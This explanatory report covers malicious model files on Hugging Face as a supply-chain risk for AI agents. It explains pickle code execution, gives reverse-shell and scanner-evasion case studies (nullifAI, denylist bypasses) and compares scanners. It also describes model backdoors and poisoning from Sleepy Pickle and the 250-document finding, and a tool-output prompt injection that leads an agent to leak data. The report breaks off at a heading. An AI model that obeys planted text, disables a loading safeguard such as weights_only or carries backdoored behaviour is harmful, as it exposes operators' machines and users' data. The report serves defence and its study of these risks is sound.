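# Malicious models on Hugging Face as a supply chain risk for AI agents

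## How a model file can run code, and where agents load models

In computer security, a malicious model usually means an AI model file, or a folder of such files, that runs an attacker's code on the computer that loads it. Most people download AI models that somebody else has trained. An attacker who plants a harmful file among those downloads reaches victims through a supplier they trust, which is called a supply chain attack. The possible victims include operators of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as running commands.

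The Hugging Face Hub (the Hub) is the largest public library of AI models, a website where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. Each model has its own folder, called a model repository, which holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which make up most of a model file), configuration files and sometimes Python code. An attacker can publish a harmful file from an ordinary account without breaking into the Hub, but the attack only works if somebody later loads the file.

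Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face, the company behind the Hub, in New York in 2016, according to the German broadcaster DW. In September, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), by Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, reported that the Hub had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, and that its customers and visitors included more than 200,000 companies. It also announced Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), published in October. The purchase has not closed. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026), published on 4 December, gives the first half of 2027 as the target, subject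 to regulators' clearance.

### Pickle, one instruction at a time

A model in use is a set of objects in a running program. To save the model, the program writes those objects to disk as a string of bytes. To load it, another program turns the bytes back into objects, a step called deserialization. Python, the language most AI software is written in, has a built-in storage format for this called pickle.

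A pickle file holds instructions as well as data. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the file as a sequence of codes for a small interpreter inside Python. The interpreter keeps values in a stack, adding and removing them from the top. Most of the codes do simple things, such as putting a number or a piece of text on the stack, or gathering the top items into a list. Two are more powerful, because one imports a Python function by name and the other calls it.

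Pickle files can call functions because Python cannot rebuild some objects just by copying stored values into place. A programmer can give a class a special method, `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to pass to it. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When a program loads the file, pickle calls the function and uses the result as the restored object. By default, pickle does not check whether the function has anything to do with restoring objects, so whoever makes the file can pick any function that Python can import on the victim's machine, including those that start other programs.

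A harmless example needs only a few lines:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This line appeared during loading",))

stored = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
restored = pickle.loads(stored)
```

The `dumps` line creates the stored bytes and prints nothing, because `__reduce__` only hands over the function `print` and a piece of text. The message appears when Python reaches the `loads` line. At that point the interpreter works through the bytes as follows:

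1. It puts two pieces of text on the stack, the module name `builtins` and the function name `print`.
2. It imports the function with that name and puts the function on the stack in place of the two names.
3. It adds the message and wraps it up as a list of arguments.
4. It calls `print` with those arguments, and the line appears on the screen.
5. It puts the result of the call on the stack and returns it as the "restored" object.

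The variable `restored` holds `None`, Python's value for nothing, because `print` returns nothing. Loading the file doesn't create a `Greeting` object. The file doesn't refer to the `Greeting` class either, so the person who loads it doesn't need a copy of the class.

Pickle is hazardous because a file's instructions run while it is being loaded. If a user loads a file and then discards it because the result doesn't look like a model, step 4 has already happened. Checking the result may not even reveal anything, because an attacker can add harmful instructions to a file that also contains a working model. The interpreter will run the harmful call and then rebuild the model as usual. The only safe time to inspect a file is before loading it, when a program can list the instructions without running them. Scanners for malicious models work this way.

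### Why PyTorch files inherit the problem

PyTorch is a widely used Python library for building and training neural networks. Its designers needed a way to save models and used pickle, which comes with Python and can store nearly any Python object. A researcher could save a whole network, the state of a half-finished training run and a dictionary of settings in one file, without anyone first having to specify what the file should contain. Python's documentation warns users to unpickle only data they trust. That warning is much harder to follow on a site with 18 million users than it was when researchers mostly passed files to colleagues.

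PyTorch reads saved files with the function `torch.load`. A modern PyTorch file, usually ending in .pt, .pth or .bin, is a ZIP archive that contains the weights as blocks of raw numbers and a small pickle file with instructions for assembling them. `torch.load` runs these instructions. When they refer to a block, it fetches the block and calls a PyTorch function that shapes the numbers into a tensor, the multidimensional array in which neural networks store their weights. Legitimate model files also need function calls, so a loader that blocked all of them could not load the model. Newer versions of PyTorch restrict by default which functions a file may call.

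A model file of several gigabytes may contain a few kilobytes of pickle data, and a harmful call takes up a few dozen bytes of that. Neither the file's size nor the model's performance reveals the call.

Other formats and loading methods differ in what they allow to run:

| What the user loads | What can run | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle and PyTorch files | Any Python function named in the file, unless the loader restricts the choice | During loading |
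| Keras files with a Lambda layer | A Python function stored inside the file | During loading or when the model first processes data |
| Repositories with remote code | Python files written by the repository's owner | When the loading library imports them, if the user has allowed it |
| safetensors files | Nothing: the file holds weights and simple metadata | Never |
| GGUF files | No Python code, but a small template script for conversations | When a program prepares text for the model |

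Keras, another neural network library, has a Lambda layer that lets a developer insert a Python function between the standard parts of a network. Numbers alone cannot represent such a function, so Keras saves it as compiled Python code. Current versions do not load these layers from Keras's own file format unless the user turns off a setting called safe mode.

Model repositories can also contain Python code, known as remote code. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to load models from the Hub, includes code for common neural network designs, so a repository that uses one of them needs to supply only weights and settings. The inventor of a new design must also supply its code, and can do so as Python files in the repository. Transformers runs these files if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Anyone can read the files first, which is an advantage over pickle,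 but the repository's owner can replace them later, and a user who does not specify an exact version will get the replacement.

Hugging Face developed safetensors as an alternative to pickle. A safetensors file begins with a plain list of each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would need a bug in the loader itself to run code through the file. Trail of Bits recommends using safetensors and only using models from trusted organizations. Safetensors doesn't protect against the rest of the repository, which can still require remote code or include a pickle version of the same weights.

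GGUF is the single-file format commonly used to run language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and metadata, including a chat template. The template is a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. If it is properly sandboxed, it can only process text, but an attacker who tampers with it can still change what the model reads.

### Harmful code and harmful weights

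A model can also do damage when its file contains no code. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes attackers who train an existing model further on poisoned data, or who alter its weights directly while it is in storage or in transit to a user. The result may be a backdoor, a behavior that appears only under particular conditions. Such a model harms people through its answers, or through the actions an agent takes based on them. It can be stored in a safetensors file as easily as in any other format, and a search for dangerous function calls won't detect it.

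A malicious pickle file, by contrast, may contain an exact copy of a reputable model's weights, and the model's answers may be excellent. The damage happens on the computer when it loads the file, even if nobody ever asks the model a question.

Poisoned weights are a serious problem in their own right. Cox (2026), in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten*, quotes Anthropic's finding that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Cox concludes that practically every language model should count as compromised from the start, but the finding only shows how few documents an attacker needs, not how many models anyone has poisoned.

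Models without safety training pose a separate risk. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July the Hub held more than 6,500 models whose makers had removed the safeguards that lead a model to refuse harmful requests. These models are labelled accurately, and the concern is that people who download them will use them to harm others.

Trail of Bits showed that an attack can also combine harmful code with harmful weights, and named the technique Sleepy Pickle. The payload, the harmful code in the pickle file, changes the model as it loads instead of attacking the computer. In one demonstration, the researchers found a small change to the weights of GPT-2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI, that made it say drinking bleach cures the flu but left its other knowledge intact. They added the change to a file containing the unaltered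 model, which increased the file's size by less than 0.1%. The code checked the computer's time zone before running, so the attack could be limited to a chosen region. In another demonstration, the payload replaced the function through which the model receives its input. The altered model recorded what users typed and revealed all of it when it received a document containing a secret trigger word.

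These were laboratory demonstrations. Trail of Bits says it developed them because an ordinary pickle payload runs in an environment the attacker cannot see in advance. Isolation from the rest of the machine, limited privileges and a firewall may leave the payload with little to steal and no way to send it out, but it can always reach the model itself. Since the payload changes the model in memory, comparing the file on disk with an earlier copy will not reveal the change.

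### The models inside an agent

In *Agentic Security*, slides for a January 2026 talk, Sotiropoulos (2026) draws an agent as a language model that plans, a memory, a set of tools, and a store of documents from which the agent can retrieve passages relevant to its task. Several of these parts may depend on a model from the Hub.

Many operators rent access to their agent's main language model instead of downloading it. In *Preventing Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, the developer Velida describes a health-tracking agent that sends its requests to Anthropic's Claude over the internet, so the main model's file is never on the developer's own servers. Operators who want to keep their data in house or avoid the fees download an open model and run it themselves.

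Agents also use smaller models alongside the main one, and these are easier to overlook. An embedding model converts a passage of text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings, and the agent uses it to search its documents and memory. Safety classifiers read incoming and outgoing text and flag attempts to manipulate the agent. Agents that talk need one model to turn speech into text and another to turn text into speech. All of these exist in open versions small enough to run on an ordinary server. A developer can usually add one with a single line of code that names a repository, and a library downloads the files on first use. Velida recommends that an agent's inventory of AI components list embedding models and safety filter settings along with the main model. This is sensible, because a team that rents its main model may not realize that it downloads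 others.

Code hidden in a model file runs with the permissions of whatever program loads the file, so the model's job hardly matters to an attacker. If that program is the agent, a 100-megabyte embedding model gives the attacker the same access as a language model a thousand times its size. In describing the Sleepy Pickle attack, Trail of Bits notes that a pickle file can corrupt other models loaded with it even if it contains no model itself. A harmful file for a minor component could therefore alter the main model too, if both run in the same Python program.

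Agents load most models at startup, from files a developer chose beforehand. An agent that can run commands may also download a model during a task, for example when a user asks it to transcribe a recording or compare two classifiers. In that case, the model may come from a repository that no person has looked at.

### Where OWASP's list places models

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its rankings of software risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after work with more than 100 specialists (OWASP, 2025). The fourth entry, ASI04, is "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". As Cox quotes it, the entry covers agents, tools and related material that come from third parties and "may be malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit". It then lists the components, starting with "models and model weights", followed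 by tools, plug-ins, datasets, other agents, the interfaces between agents, registries and update channels. *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities*, a training course by the security company Snyk, gives the same scope, including models and weights.

A malicious file from the Hub plainly falls within that definition, but the examples OWASP gives are of another kind. The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, illustrates ASI04 with an exploit of the connection between agents and GitHub, the site where programmers store code. That connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. Sotiropoulos's slides describe an attack of this type, which involves no model file. An attacker plants text that the GitHub tool returns to the agent. The agent mistakes the text for guidance about its next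 step, then uses its own valid credentials to leak data or delete a repository.

The emphasis goes back to an early public draft of OWASP's entry, *ASI04*. The draft left the corruption of weights and training data mainly to OWASP's older list for language model applications, and reserved the new entry for components that agents load, swap or share while running. Its five scenarios involve a coding assistant, a software package, two tool connections and a library of prompts. The published wording is broader and covers both fixed components and those loaded at run time.

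Research on agents has moved in the same direction as the draft. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) argues that agents shift the point of attack from what developers build in beforehand to what the agent takes in as it works, and it sorts the threats into those that arrive through data and those that arrive through tools. This shift in attention makes sense because a language model that acts on whatever it reads is a newer kind of weakness than pickle. But a model file doesn't fit neatly into either stage, before the agent runs or while it works. Developers usually choose the file in advance, like any other software component, but its code runs when it is loaded, which may be at start-up or halfway through a task. OWASP's list splits the attack in a similar way. ASI04 covers how the file reached the agent, while the summary of ASI05, "Unexpected Code Execution", in Sotiropoulos's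 slides includes deserialization.

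## JFrog's 2024 report, Protect AI's scans and the number of malicious models

In early 2024, two security software companies published counts of dangerous models on the Hub. JFrog counted about 100, and Protect AI counted 3,354. The counts differ mostly because the companies chose to count different things. Both figures are out of date, since the Hub has grown several times over, but people still use the same definitions when they argue about how common malicious models are.

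### A reverse shell in a PyTorch model

The lower figure comes from JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog was scanning every new upload to the Hub several times a day when it found goober2, a PyTorch model from a new user named baller423. Its researchers inspected the file with Fickling, a Trail of Bits tool for pickle files. The uploader appeared to have used `__reduce__`, the method in the harmless example above, to start a reverse shell, which is a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Firewalls often allow outgoing connections like this one while blocking incoming ones.

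The payload first checked the operating system. On Linux or a Mac, it connected a command line's input and output to a fixed internet address, working in the background so that loading could continue. On Windows, it kept trying the address until something answered, then started PowerShell, a Windows command-line program, and passed text between PowerShell and the address. This blocked the loading program until the session ended, so a victim might have noticed that the model never finished loading. On either system, whoever controlled the address could have read files, copied passwords or installed software.

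After goober2 disappeared from the Hub, JFrog found the same payload in other models. The copy in star23/baller13 differed only in the address and port number, and pointed to a machine in a data center. The model's Hub page had a warning not to download it. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) later identified ten malicious models from the user star23. The models were labeled "for research use", and their reverse shells pointed to Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, among other places.

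### Researchers or attackers?

JFrog concluded that researchers or AI practitioners may have made these models, and there is some evidence for this. The address in goober2 belonged to KREONET, a network for South Korean universities and research institutes. There was also a warning not to download a file, which a criminal would have little reason to give.

Neither clue is conclusive. An attacker can take over a university computer and use it as a relay, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that star23's scattered addresses may have been proxies hiding the real location. The warning may have been meant as an excuse. It would not have protected everyone, because a program that downloads a model by name never displays the model's page.

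JFrog also objected that security researchers should not publish working exploits. A researcher can prove that a file can run code by harmless means, such as opening a calculator or sending a short signal to a server. A shell that connects to a real address goes well beyond that. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle the motive, since a careless researcher or a criminal could have written the same file, and the danger to anyone who loaded it was the same either way.

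There is little evidence of real victims. Users reported another of star23's models, baller8, for containing a dangerous payload, and the Hub blocked it after several reports. JFrog took the reports as a sign that these users had been victims. Some may have been, but others could have reported the file without loading it, after inspecting it or seeing a warning about it. JFrog does not describe any stolen data or damaged machines.

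To learn what the uploader intended, JFrog set up a honeypot, a decoy computer cut off from its sensitive networks. The researchers stocked it with fake credentials and the kind of software a data scientist uses, then connected it to the attacker's server. The server accepted the connection, which showed that the address was live, but it sent no commands, and the connection broke off after a day. The uploader may have been a researcher who only wanted to see whether the shell worked, or an attacker who recognized the decoy or wasn't watching.

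### What JFrog's 100 models contained

JFrog reported finding around 100 malicious models. It said it had excluded false positives and counted only models with "real, harmful payloads". According to the news summary *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% were PyTorch models and the rest were Keras models. About half could hijack objects on the user's device, a loose category, and about 20% opened a reverse shell. That makes roughly 20 models of the same general kind as goober2. JFrog did not say how many models it had scanned, so its count cannot be converted into a rate. Press coverage on 28 February 2024, such as Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users' machines* (2024), had already changed "around 100" to "at least 100".

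JFrog says in the same post that most "malicious" payloads are really attempts by researchers and bug bounty hunters (people who find flaws for a reward) to get code to run, which is hard to reconcile with its definition. One of its examples opens the calculator on a Mac. If many of the 100 models were like that, far fewer than 100 were built to hurt anyone.

JFrog's own researchers uploaded a test model under the account name MustEr to show that a payload could get past the Hub's scanner. A year later, JFrog (2025) wrote that another model in the MustEr account, which opens the Windows calculator, showed "clear malicious intent". Opening the calculator proves that the file can run commands, and an attacker could replace that command with a harmful one, but it is poor evidence of malicious intent.

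### Models that can run code

The higher figure comes from Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value*, published in January 2024. The company had scanned more than 400,000 models on the Hub with ModelScan, its free scanner. It found 3,354 that used functions that can run arbitrary code when somebody loads or uses the model, which is at most 0.84% of the models scanned.

The Hub had not marked 1,347 of these models, or 40%, as unsafe. Protect AI attributed most of the misses to the Hub's scanner, which then read only pickle files. ModelScan also looked for Keras Lambda layers and custom operators in TensorFlow, another library for building neural networks. But a few of the missed models contained calls that the Hub's scanner should have recognized.

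A model that can run code may still be harmless. One of Protect AI's examples, judging by its name, generates in-between frames for video. Others looked much more suspicious. A Lambda layer in the model opendiffusion/sentimentcheck downloaded a program from a web address and ran it, and an account named facebook-llama was apparently posing as Meta. Protect AI did not say how many of the 3,354 looked this suspicious.

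Press coverage did not always keep these distinctions. On the day the figures came out, Axios reported in *New tool will scan AI models for malware* that Protect AI had found 3,354 models "that had malicious code". The article was about the launch of Guardian, a scanner that Protect AI sells to companies, and Protect AI's own post ended by recommending it. JFrog's report also ended by promoting its own products. Both companies stood to gain from large numbers, though their findings may still be accurate.

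By the following year, Protect AI was scanning models for the Hub. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported that by 1 April the company had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, about seven per affected model. If each of those models had its own repository, the scanner had flagged 3.7% of repositories.

This rate is more than four times the January 2024 rate, but that doesn't show the Hub had become four times as dangerous, because Protect AI had added four detection modules since October 2024 and covered more file formats. It also treated any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, "regardless of intent". It reasoned that attackers can disguise a payload as an innocent script or a normal extension of an AI library, so reading the code cannot prove that a file is safe. That rule is sensible for a bank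 deciding which files to let into its network, but using it to count attacks gives a number that is far too high.

JFrog, by contrast, complained in March 2025 that scanning flagged too many safe models. It examined all the models on the Hub labelled "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of them to be false positives. More than 28,000 others were labelled "suspicious", including a legitimate model with 3 million monthly downloads. Users who see so many warnings on safe models will learn to ignore the warnings. Many of the false alarms came from `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to fetch a function that runs system commands, but an image recognition model may use it to fetch one of its own processing steps.

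JFrog published this criticism while announcing a competing scanner for the Hub, so it had a motive to find fault with the existing labels. However, independent research supports its criticism about `getattr`. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of the function in models on the Hub, none of them malicious.

### Models with malicious code

Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, built a detection system called MalHug. They ran it for more than three months on a copy of the Hub kept by Ant Group, a financial technology company. Like other scanners, MalHug first searches for suspicious functions. It then extracts the code those functions would run and traces where the data goes. Programs normally read a computer's settings and send data over a network, but code that sends those settings to an unknown server is probably stealing them. MalHug also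 searches for known malicious patterns, such as reverse shell commands. Experienced researchers then reviewed the findings by hand.

Of 705,991 model repositories, 91 were malicious, or about 1 in 7,800. Attackers used pickle or related formats in 76 of them and Keras Lambda layers in the other 15. The total included 133,058 repositories that contained no model. Excluding those raises the rate to about 1 in 6,300.

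Even this stricter count includes proofs of concept as well as attacks. The most clearly criminal code that Zhao and colleagues describe was in a script for loading a dataset, not in a model. It closed Chrome, decrypted the saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server.

Two studies from 2026 instead ran each model in a monitored environment and recorded what it did. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) covered 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025. The system flagged 23, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested 105,000 models uploaded to the Hub between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. They describe only two as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell and went undetected for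 three days. The other collected information about the computer and sent it out.

| Source | What it counted | Flagged | Examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, April 2025 | "Unsafe/suspicious" issues of any kind | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories | 1 in 27 |
| Protect AI, January 2024 | Ability to run arbitrary code | 3,354 | Over 400,000 | 1 in 120 |
| Ali and Case, 2026 | Harmful action when run | 41 | 105,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
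| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, 2026 | Harmful action when run, confirmed by hand | 23 | 77,974 files | 1 in 3,400 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Malicious code, including some proofs of concept | 91 | 705,991 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Ali and Case, 2026 | Real-world malware | 2 | 105,000 | 1 in 52,500 |

The broadest measure of "malicious models" gives a rate nearly 2,000 times that of the narrowest. A number quoted without its definition could therefore refer to either a common nuisance or something very rare.

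Both 2026 studies in the table found higher rates than MalHug. Attacks may have become more common since 2024, but the samples differ too much to show it. The 2026 study of PyTorch and Keras files left out the safer formats, which raises its rate, while MalHug's total covered every format and many older models. JFrog's *Software Supply Chain State of the Union 2025* (2025) did report a roughly 6.5-fold rise in malicious uploads to the Hub during 2024, but it didn't give the starting number.

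JFrog's latest count, in its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026), is 495 models with live payloads. The Hub gained 1.4 million models in 2025. If all 495 were among them, the rate was about 1 in 2,800, close to what the two academic studies found.

These rates don't measure the chance that a given download will be harmful, because people don't pick models at random. The reverse shell that Ali and Case discovered had 108 downloads, while the legitimate model labeled "suspicious" had 3 million a month. One payload in a popular model could reach more machines than hundreds of payloads in rarely used models. JFrog gives two examples from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. One campaign in 2025 leaked 83,000 passwords, keys and other secrets through eight packages, while another published about 80,000 packages and did no direct harm to users.

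## The nullifAI models of 2025 and the Hub's scanning

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models on the Hub that contained reverse shells but were not labeled "unsafe". The Hub was already scanning pickle files for dangerous function calls, and these files contained such calls. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI because it got around the AI community's existing protections.

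One repository was called glockr1/ballr7, and the other had a name made up mostly of zeros. Both payloads worked much like the one JFrog had found in goober2 a year earlier. The name ballr7 resembles baller423 and baller13 from JFrog's report, but anyone could have imitated those names after JFrog published them.

ReversingLabs thought the models looked like proofs of concept for a new method. The uploader had not copied a popular model or used a misspelling of a well-known name, both common ways to attract downloads. ReversingLabs does not describe any victims.

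### Why PickleScan missed the payloads

The Hub checks pickle files with PickleScan, an open-source scanner. According to Hugging Face, Matthieu Maitre started the project, and the company joined it because it had built a similar tool. PickleScan identifies the functions a file would import and checks them against a denylist, a list of forbidden functions. To do this, it has to find and read the pickle data.

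PyTorch normally packs its files as ZIP archives, but the nullifAI files were 7z archives. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. The 7z format also made the attack much weaker, because PyTorch's `torch.load` cannot open it by default. A victim would have had to unpack the file and load its contents some other way, and few people would do that for an unknown model.

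When the researchers unpacked the archives themselves, they found that the pickle data was broken shortly after the payload. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before judging its functions, while Python carries out each instruction as it reads it. Python would therefore run the payload at the start of the file and open the reverse shell before reaching the damaged part and stopping with an error. The user would probably assume that the download was corrupted.

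ReversingLabs tested this with two harmless files. The first was a valid pickle file that wrote a line of text to disk when loaded, and the second was a copy with a fault added just before the end. PickleScan warned about the valid file, but for the broken one it only reported an error and did not identify the dangerous function. Loading either file wrote the text to disk. The test is more worrying than the two models because it shows that damaged data could hide a payload without an unusual archive.

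ReversingLabs reported the models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken pickle files.

Soon after that repair, the software security company Sonatype reported four more flaws that could let malicious files past PickleScan, all fixed by version 0.0.23. JFrog later announced another three. Sonatype, JFrog and ReversingLabs all sell security products, and ReversingLabs used its report to point out that its own scanner had flagged both models. But anyone could repeat its test with a valid file and a broken one.

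### The Hub's five scanners

The Hub now shows results from five scanners:

| Scanner | What it looks for | What a user sees |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Functions that a pickle file would import | A list of the imports, with suspicious ones highlighted |
| ClamAV | Known malware in files of any kind | A badge marking the file as ok or infected |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Ways to run code through pickle, Keras and other model formats | An alert with a link to a detailed report |
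| JFrog | Code inside model files, and signs that it is harmful | JFrog's verdict on the file |
| VirusTotal | Anything that dozens of antivirus engines recognize as harmful | The overall result, with a link to a public report |

A scanner's warning does not normally stop a download. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that users see a warning if a repository contains an unsafe file, and it advises the owner to remove the file. Hugging Face can also take down a repository itself, as it did with the nullifAI models after someone reported them. An agent that downloads a model by name won't see the warning.

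The Hub scans files each time somebody uploads a change, and a new file has no badge until the scan finishes, which can take a few minutes. Hugging Face says a scanning error can also leave a file without a badge, and PickleScan produced only an error for ReversingLabs' broken file. A cautious user should treat a missing badge as an unknown result.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that ClamAV, a general antivirus program, catches many dangerous files but does not cover pickle attacks. Cisco has since agreed to supply an updated ClamAV engine with custom detection and to scan every public file on the Hub, including model files. VirusTotal, whose results have appeared on the Hub since October 2025, combines many antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2025) said it was also adding tools made for model files, including PickleScan and Protect AI's ModelScan.

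Some evidence suggests that general antivirus tools still struggle to detect malicious models. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) compared the Hub's scan results for three sample models from earlier research. PickleScan flagged all three and ClamAV flagged none, even though one of them openly called an operating system command. VirusTotal flagged one, which only one of its 77 engines had detected. Three models are too few to give a detection rate, but clean results from ClamAV and VirusTotal are weak evidence that a pickle file is safe.

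The two scanners from specialist companies, Guardian and JFrog's, do more. Guardian checks public repositories, and reports from bug bounty hunters expand its coverage, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. To avoid the kind of false alarms that JFrog had criticized, its scanner reconstructs the code hidden in a file and traces what that code does with data, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

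The scanners can disagree because they use different methods. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that Hugging Face may mark a model as dangerous when JFrog's product does not, and vice versa. A developer who sees one warning and four clean results must decide which to believe.

### Why Hugging Face still accepts pickle

Hugging Face could avoid most of this work by refusing pickle files. When it announced a partnership with the cloud security company Wiz, it described three options: ban pickle, do nothing, or allow it while reducing the risk. It said it chose the third "for now" because the AI community still used pickle heavily, often for tests or other low-risk work where people preferred a familiar format to a safer one.

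The company described the work as a burden on its engineers and complained that large technology and security companies had contributed little to a solution. It also warned that it might stop supporting pickle, and urged developers to move to safetensors. In July 2026, it still wrote in its documentation that pickle "isn't going anywhere soon".

Wiz's researchers had already used pickle to run their own code inside the Hugging Face environment that runs models for users. Hugging Face fixed the flaws they found and separated that environment more strictly from the rest of its systems.

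A ban would protect careless users, but it would also block older models that nobody has converted. The compromise keeps those models available and leaves much of the risk to the people who download them. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is not foolproof, that it doesn't actively check Python packages for safety, and that users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe. An experienced security team can make that decision, but many people who download models don't know what a list of imported functions means.

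### Denylists and allowlists

A denylist can miss malicious pickle files even if it includes the few Python functions whose obvious purpose is to run other code or start programs. Thousands of other functions in Python's own library and in popular packages call those functions internally. An attacker can name one of these wrappers in a pickle file and get the same effect without using a forbidden name. To prevent this, the list's maintainers have to find every wrapper.

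*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng et al., 2025) reports 133 functions that an attacker could exploit, 89% of which got past Protect AI's scanner, the best of the four tested. Protect AI acknowledged some of the findings and upgraded its scanner, so the 89% figure applies to the earlier version.

An allowlist instead permits only the functions on it, so it automatically blocks a newly discovered wrapper that nobody has approved. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how developers can add one line of code to their program to enforce such a list while a file is loading.

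The drawback is that no single list can stay complete. Legitimate models need many different functions, each AI library has its own, and new versions add more. When Pradhan and colleagues ran Fickling on 3,000 harmless models, it flagged 2,834 of them, or 94%. It also caught all 3,000 of their malicious models, as expected of a scanner that flags nearly everything.

Such a high false alarm rate makes an allowlist almost useless for finding malicious models on the Hub, where they are rare. If one model in 2,600 is malicious, the rate Ali and Case measured, a scanner with Fickling's results would flag about 2,450 harmless models for every malicious one. An allowlist makes more sense for a company that uses only a handful of models and can approve the functions each one needs.

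The Hub's version of PickleScan combines both kinds of list. It classifies some functions as safe and others as dangerous, and shows users the rest to judge for themselves. Liu and colleagues object that this adds to the warnings users learn to ignore, and that even attentive users may not recognize a threat, because many of the exploitable functions have innocent-sounding names.

Combining the lists also failed to stop a newer attack. Pradhan and colleagues found that the strongest of their three attacks went undetected in 63% of tests across five open-source tools. None of the Hub's five scanners flagged a sample of it.

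### PyTorch's restricted loading

The nullifAI payloads escaped detection because the scanner and the loading program read the file differently. PyTorch avoids that problem by putting an allowlist in the loader, through a setting called `weights_only` that `torch.load` has used by default since version 2.6.

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that `weights_only` replaces Python's ordinary pickle interpreter with a more limited one, which imports nothing while loading and can call only a fixed set of functions needed to rebuild tensors, dictionaries and other simple objects. If the file needs anything else, loading stops with an error. A typical reverse shell would fail at this point, even if the end of the file were damaged, because the loader blocks the call before it runs.

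PyTorch's developers warned users about the new default well in advance, starting with version 2.4. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki cited a recent case at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, to explain why the change was needed. An intern there had attacked the training of large models, partly by inserting code into saved model files. Because the attacker was an insider, trusting only files from one's own organization would not have helped.

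The restriction causes far fewer false alarms than Fickling does. In a test by Pradhan and colleagues, it rejected 54 of the 3,000 harmless models (1.8%). They also cite an earlier study in which it rejected 219 of 1,496 models (about 15%). The models it rejects tend to store more than plain weights. For example, files containing a whole network object no longer load by default.

Users can get around a rejection by approving the missing functions or by turning `weights_only` off. PyTorch's error message describes both options and warns that turning it off can let the file run any code. A developer in a hurry may turn it off anyway, and so might an agent whose task is to get the model working. Some software turns it off for its users. Liu and colleagues found that NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building AI models, did this to remain usable. An operator who cannot inspect every library can set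 an environment variable, outside the program's code, that forces the restriction back on for all calls to `torch.load`, though some models may then fail to load.

The `weights_only` setting protects users only when they load a file with `torch.load`. Other Python libraries have their own functions for loading pickle data, and the setting would not have protected a victim who unpacked a nullifAI file and opened it with Python's ordinary pickle loader.

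The restriction has also had flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) records one in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let an attacker run commands even with `weights_only` turned on. Version 2.6 fixed it, but Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another that remained until version 2.10. An attacker could use a malicious file to corrupt memory and possibly run code.

Pradhan and colleagues report another way past the `weights_only` restriction, which worked for 961 of the 1,000 models they tested it with. They call it the first attack to evade `weights_only`, but the flaw fixed in PyTorch 2.6 had already allowed that. Their method only works if the victim has first installed a tampered Python package, which might be a step in the model's instructions. Installing an attacker's package is dangerous even if the victim never loads the model, so the result is stronger evidence of the risk in following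 a stranger's setup instructions than of a weakness in PyTorch's list. Agents that follow a repository's instructions to set up models could also install such a package.

Operators who must use PyTorch files are better protected by restricted loading in an up-to-date version than by a clean scan, because restricted loading limits what a file can do when it loads. PyTorch's developers still don't consider this enough to make unknown files safe, and they warn *torch.load* users, "Never load data from an untrusted source."

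### The July 2026 breach

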